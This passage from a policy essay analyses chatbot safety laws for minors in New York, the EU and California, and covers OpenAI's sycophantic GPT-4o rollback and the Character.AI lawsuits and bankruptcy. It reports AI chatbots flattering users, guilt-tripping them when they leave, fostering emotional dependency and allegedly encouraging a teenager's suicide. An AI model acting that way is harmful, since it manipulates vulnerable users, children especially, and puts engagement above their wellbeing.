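Others cover the promotion of self-harm, encouragement to keep secrets, and sexual material. The attorney general can add features by regulation.

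The law covers almost any generative AI that people can talk to in ordinary language, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as to companion chatbots. It exempts customer service bots and research or technical assistants only if they can't respond on other subjects, so a general chatbot that a pupil uses for homework isn't exempt.

The age rule gives companies a strong reason to change their products. A company may offer the listed features only to people whose age it has checked, and it can't accept a user's word that they are an adult. Anyone it hasn't checked must get the child's version. A company that removed the features for everyone in New York wouldn't have to check ages.

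Only one clause mentions engagement, and it bans only outputs that optimise engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could still train a chatbot to lengthen conversations as long as the guardrails held, and the law leaves the company to write most of them. The clauses on flattery and emotional appeals probably matter more. They would cover attempts by some companion apps to make people feel guilty when they try to say goodbye.

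The text defines fourteen terms, but not "flattery", "sycophancy" or "session". Brinsa repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a child confides in a chatbot and it replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." A regulator could treat this as encouragement or as flattery. Isley and colleagues found that common measures of sycophancy also penalise tact. A company that relied on them might therefore make its chatbot needlessly cold.

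A more serious flaw in the memory clause is that it has no exception for safety. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a chocolate bar on Tuesday, the law may prohibit the chatbot from using Monday's conversation to warn them. The same problem arises if a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm it trained on that data. Losing a model trained on children's chats could cost a company far more than the fine, so the company has a reason to change its training as well as its filters.

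### Europe's dependency test

In May 2026 the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote for the European Parliament's research service. On 17 September the European Commission proposed one in the KIDS Act, which the Parliament and member states must still approve. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, examines the act's Article 14, which applies to companions and general chatbots that minors can use.

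Under Article 14(1)(a), companies must avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Article 14(1)(b) stops a chatbot from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. That exception should allow the allergy warning that New York may forbid. Companies must also assess risks before release and, except for the smallest firms, monitor them afterwards. A social network or game can't switch a chatbot on automatically for minors or display it prominently.

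The European test is closer to the harm that worries lawmakers, because the Commission's proposal concerns how repeated replies affect a child over time. New York bans a flattering reply whether or not it affects the child. Roeingh's example is a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely, tells them it missed them and invites them back whenever they feel misunderstood. Together, these messages could teach the child to rely on the chatbot instead of other people, even though each one seems harmless.

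It is also much harder to apply. A teenager who returns every evening for comfort may be dependent on the chatbot or simply find it useful, and the same feature can affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. Roeingh points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly mention model training, although training can produce warm, agreeable replies that feel like friendship.

### How a company could test its product

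A company could check much of New York's list with scripted conversations. Testers would pose as children, ask the chatbot to praise a bad plan, try to leave, and return the next day to see whether it used what they had told it. They would need many attempts, because the law covers a prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction.

If a company runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no violations, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If the chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day with minors in New York, there could still be up to 100 violations a day. If a court counted each one separately and imposed the maximum penalty, the total would be $2.5 million a day. The law doesn't settle whether courts should count violations separately, or whether a single stray reply counts as "providing" a feature. California's new law, SB 1119, instead requires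 reasonable measures, risk assessments and independent audits, according to Brinsa, so careful testing would itself help a company show that it had complied.

Testing properly for dependency would require a randomised trial in which some teenagers used a chatbot that sends messages saying it missed them, and others used the same chatbot without those messages. With about 400 teenagers in each group, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting an effect half that size with the same chance would require nearly 1,600 in each group. The trial would need to run for weeks or months, and parents would have to let their children use a feature that the company suspected might harm them.

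An average can also hide a large effect on a few children. If the messages raised dependency by two standard deviations in one teenager out of 50 and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.04 standard deviations.

Companies will probably prefer a quicker test, in which an AI plays a lonely 13-year-old over a simulated month. They could count how often the chatbot acts hurt when the child leaves, claims to be irreplaceable or discourages the child from seeing friends. This would detect manipulative behaviour at low cost, but it would measure dependency only if a longer study had shown that these replies predict it.

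### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update without being required to by a chatbot law, since none was in force. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and began restoring the previous version on Monday, after users posted examples of its absurd praise over the weekend. OpenAI blamed its own training changes and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

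Publicity is the most likely cause of this reversal. Users in the A/B test liked the new version, so customer demand favored keeping it. OpenAI acted once the flattery became embarrassing, and might not have done so if the flattery had been subtler.

The break reminders that OpenAI introduced in August 2025 are harder to explain. California legislators were then considering a bill to require reminders every three hours for users known to be minors, and it became law in October. OpenAI may have acted because it expected the rule, wanted to answer critics or believed the reminders were good for users, and the timing is consistent with all three.

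Later that August, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the suicide of their son Adam. The company announced parental controls within days and released them in September. It had already been working on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but the lawsuit and the news coverage probably explain why it acted so quickly. The effects of the two are hard to separate.

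Publicity also seems to have been enough to get Meta to change its chatbot policy. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after the reporters asked about them.

### Character.AI

The strongest case for liability is Character.AI, a platform where people chat with AI characters. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. More families sued that year. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within a month. It offered them interactive stories instead.

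The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators. California's law, signed two weeks earlier, didn't require a ban. The company went further than the law required while families were suing it, so it was probably trying to limit its liability. Publicity presumably contributed too. Customer demand is an unlikely cause, since the teenagers the ban excluded were using the product.

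In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with families in several states on undisclosed terms. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, alleging that it marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026). Because the family cases never went to trial, no jury decided which features were defective. Other developers learned that a lawsuit can be expensive, but they still don't know exactly which features to remove.

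Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the Delaware court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. However, the engagement-driven company's accounts suggest that lawsuits did not cause its bankruptcy.

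Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, even with advertising. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's filings described its business as unsustainable even without the legal costs. The cost of running the chatbots is therefore more likely than the legal costs to be the main cause of the bankruptcy. The company had also added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, both of which earn more when people keep coming back.

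On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a company called Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of just over $32 million. Disney would pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

The buyer of Character.ai won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18, most likely because of legal pressure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for a sale, but that the standard contract offered to bidders included none of them.

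The sale also shows a weakness of liability as an incentive. Character.AI asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. If the court agrees, the new owner could run much the same product without paying people the product has already harmed. The two bids total about $52 million, and the company owes more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A family that won a large award might collect very little of it. The threat of damages therefore deters a rich company like OpenAI more than a start-up already running out of money.

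Lawsuits also address only severe harm. A teenager who sees friends slightly less often because of a chatbot is unlikely to find a lawyer, even if a million others have had the same experience. One advantage of liability over a statute is that a court can consider what a product did to someone without a legislature first having to define sycophancy.

### Compliance is not redirected research

Compliance with these laws does not show that companies have redirected their research. A company could obey New York's law by checking ages and instructing its existing model not to flatter minors, while its researchers kept training the adult version to retain users. Character.AI's ban kept teenagers out of open-ended chat but did not improve it for adults. The company's interactive stories were a different product, but nothing published shows whether building them took researchers away from other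 work.

The laws' staggered start dates could help researchers measure how the laws affect products. Researchers could hold identical conversations from accounts in Oregon and in a state without a law, before and after Oregon's rules take effect. But if a company changed its chatbot everywhere at once, this comparison would show no effect even though the law had worked.

### The case against the laws

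The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, accepts that chatbots need rules to protect children but thinks legislators are choosing the wrong ones. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills and warns of a patchwork of laws that would be costly to follow and do little for children. The mistakes Ambrose lists include age checks for everyone, warning labels, time limits and scapegoating sycophancy. She prefers parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide, and more research.

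State laws differ, but all twelve include disclosure and crisis rules that a company can meet with one set of features. The differences matter more where the laws conflict. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to do more for users who repeatedly show signs of crisis. Recognising these users may require remembering earlier conversations, which New York restricts for minors. A federal law could resolve this conflict, but a weak one that overrode state laws would also remove the strongest protections.

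Age checks burden every adult who has to prove their age and create a risk that the data will leak. New York reduces that risk by requiring companies to delete the information immediately in most cases and to offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous. Ambrose's alternative is a setting on phones and computers that lets parents mark the user as a child, so apps don't have to collect anything extra. This is simpler and more private, but it doesn't protect a child whose parents never switch it on.

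Critics also expect children to lose useful products. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, argues that New York's law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework help, according to Brinsa. It also argues that the law's vague language threatens free speech. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* raised similar objections to an earlier draft and also opposed letting individuals sue. The final version leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

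Supporters can fairly reply that a chatbot can teach algebra without flattering a pupil or claiming to have feelings. More than 20 organisations and 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed the bill, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it. But the memory clause and the ban on personal opinions restrict much more than flattery. A tutor that can't remember that a pupil has dyslexia would teach less well, and a cautious company might withdraw it from under-18s.

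ITIF's complaint about sycophancy is weaker for adults than for children. Cheng and colleagues found clear short-term harm from flattering advice, but they and the other researchers who tested flattery recruited only adults. Legislators have applied the findings to teenagers, who may be more vulnerable.

Compliance costs could also favour large companies. If age checks and testing cost $500,000 a year, a company with 100 million users pays half a cent per user, while one with 50,000 pays $10. New York's law has no exemption for small firms. The European proposal exempts the smallest firms from monitoring after release, but dependence on a chatbot harms a child just as much when a small firm made it. A public test that any developer could run for free would lower these costs without exempting anyone.
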